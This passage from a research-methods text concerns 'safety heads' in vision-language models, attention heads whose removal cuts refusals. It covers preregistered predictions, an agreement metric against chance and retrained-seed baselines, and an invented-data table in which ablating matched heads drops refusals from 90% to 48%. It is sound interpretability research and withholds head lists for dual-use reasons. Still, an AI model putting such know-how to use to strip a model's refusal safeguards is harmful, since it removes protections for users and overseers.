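Researchers can easily adjust a pattern found after the fact to fit new results. In Frank's data, changing the screening procedure moved the gate candidate in Llama-3.3-70B from a relative depth of 0.96 to 0.33. To prevent such adjustments, researchers would fix their procedure using some lineages, then publish predictions for a VLM from another lineage.

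Researchers can fix a rule in advance that selects heads from their behaviour on harmless inputs, since they can't predict head numbers in an unrelated model. They should also predict how many heads the rule will select, at what depths, and how much removing them will reduce refusals. These predictions should be more accurate than those from simpler rules, such as choosing heads at the same relative depth or heads that carry the answer to any question about an image.

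Publishing lists of safety heads could help people disable refusals, so Li and colleagues release no lists of neuron positions. Researchers could instead publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the predicted list, to prove they didn't change it later, and share the list itself only with other groups checking the result.

Suppose model A has 24 safety heads, and researchers match each one to a head in model B without using any data on refusals. They choose the matches from 240 heads in the layers where safety heads are expected, and 24 of those 240 are safety heads. On average, random matching would pair $24 \times 24/240 = 2.4$ of model A's safety heads with safety heads in model B.

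| Model compared with A (invented data) | Matched heads that are safety heads | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Random matching | 2.4 of 24 | 0 |
| A trained again from a new seed | 15 of 24 | 1 |
| Model B, another lineage | 12 of 24 | 0.76 |
| Model C, a third lineage | 4 of 24 | 0.13 |

The agreement score compares each result with both baselines:

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{\text{observed} - \text{chance}}{\text{same architecture} - \text{chance}}$$

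For model B, this is $(12 - 2.4)/(15 - 2.4) = 0.76$, so B resembles A about three quarters as much as a retrained copy of A does. Without the retrained copy for comparison, 12 of 24 might have looked like a poor match. Model C's result would arise by chance about one time in five. If the retrained copy had matched only four heads, the test could not have distinguished a different family from a different seed.

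Suppose the researchers also predicted that removing the matched heads would lower refusals by at least 30 percentage points. The prediction holds in B, where refusals fall from 90% to 48%, while removing any of 250 random groups of heads from the same layers leaves them at 79% or higher. It fails in C, where refusals fall only from 88% to 80% and removing some random groups lowers them as much. If a separate search in C then found other heads whose removal lowered refusals to 45%, the claim that safety heads are present would still hold in all three models, but the claim that the models share one mechanism would be doubtful.

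### Results for and against each claim

| Claim | Supporting result | Refuting result |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | In every lineage, removing a small group of heads lowers judged refusals far more than removing any matched random group, and harmless tasks are unaffected. | A VLM refuses reliably, but a search able to find such a group finds none. |
| Share | The fraction of heads needed to remove half of the refusals is similar across sizes and lineages. | The fraction changes steadily with size, or differs between lineages much more than between seeds. |
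| Depth | Heads with the same role have similar relative depths in every lineage, and predictions based on this hold in new models. | Depths differ widely between lineages, and by more than they do between seeds. |
| Mechanism | Patching finds the same steps in each model, and matched heads agree nearly as well as in retrained copies. | Blocking the same step stops refusals in one model but not in another, even after a search for backups. |
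| Address | A VLM and its parent share about as many safety heads, by number, as two rankings of one model. | The overlap is no better than chance among the heads of the same layers. |

The address claim applies only within a lineage, so low overlap between unrelated models wouldn't be evidence against it. The other claims could be partly true. For example, safety heads might be at a similar depth in all adapted VLMs but not in native ones, or they might use the same mechanism across models for text but not for images.

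Failing to find safety heads in a model is evidence that it has none only if the search would have found them. Researchers could test the search on small VLMs trained to refuse according to a known rule, after confirming which heads apply that rule, much as Bayat Makou and colleagues trained transformers with two known mechanisms. If the search missed those heads, finding none in a larger model would be weak evidence that it has none.
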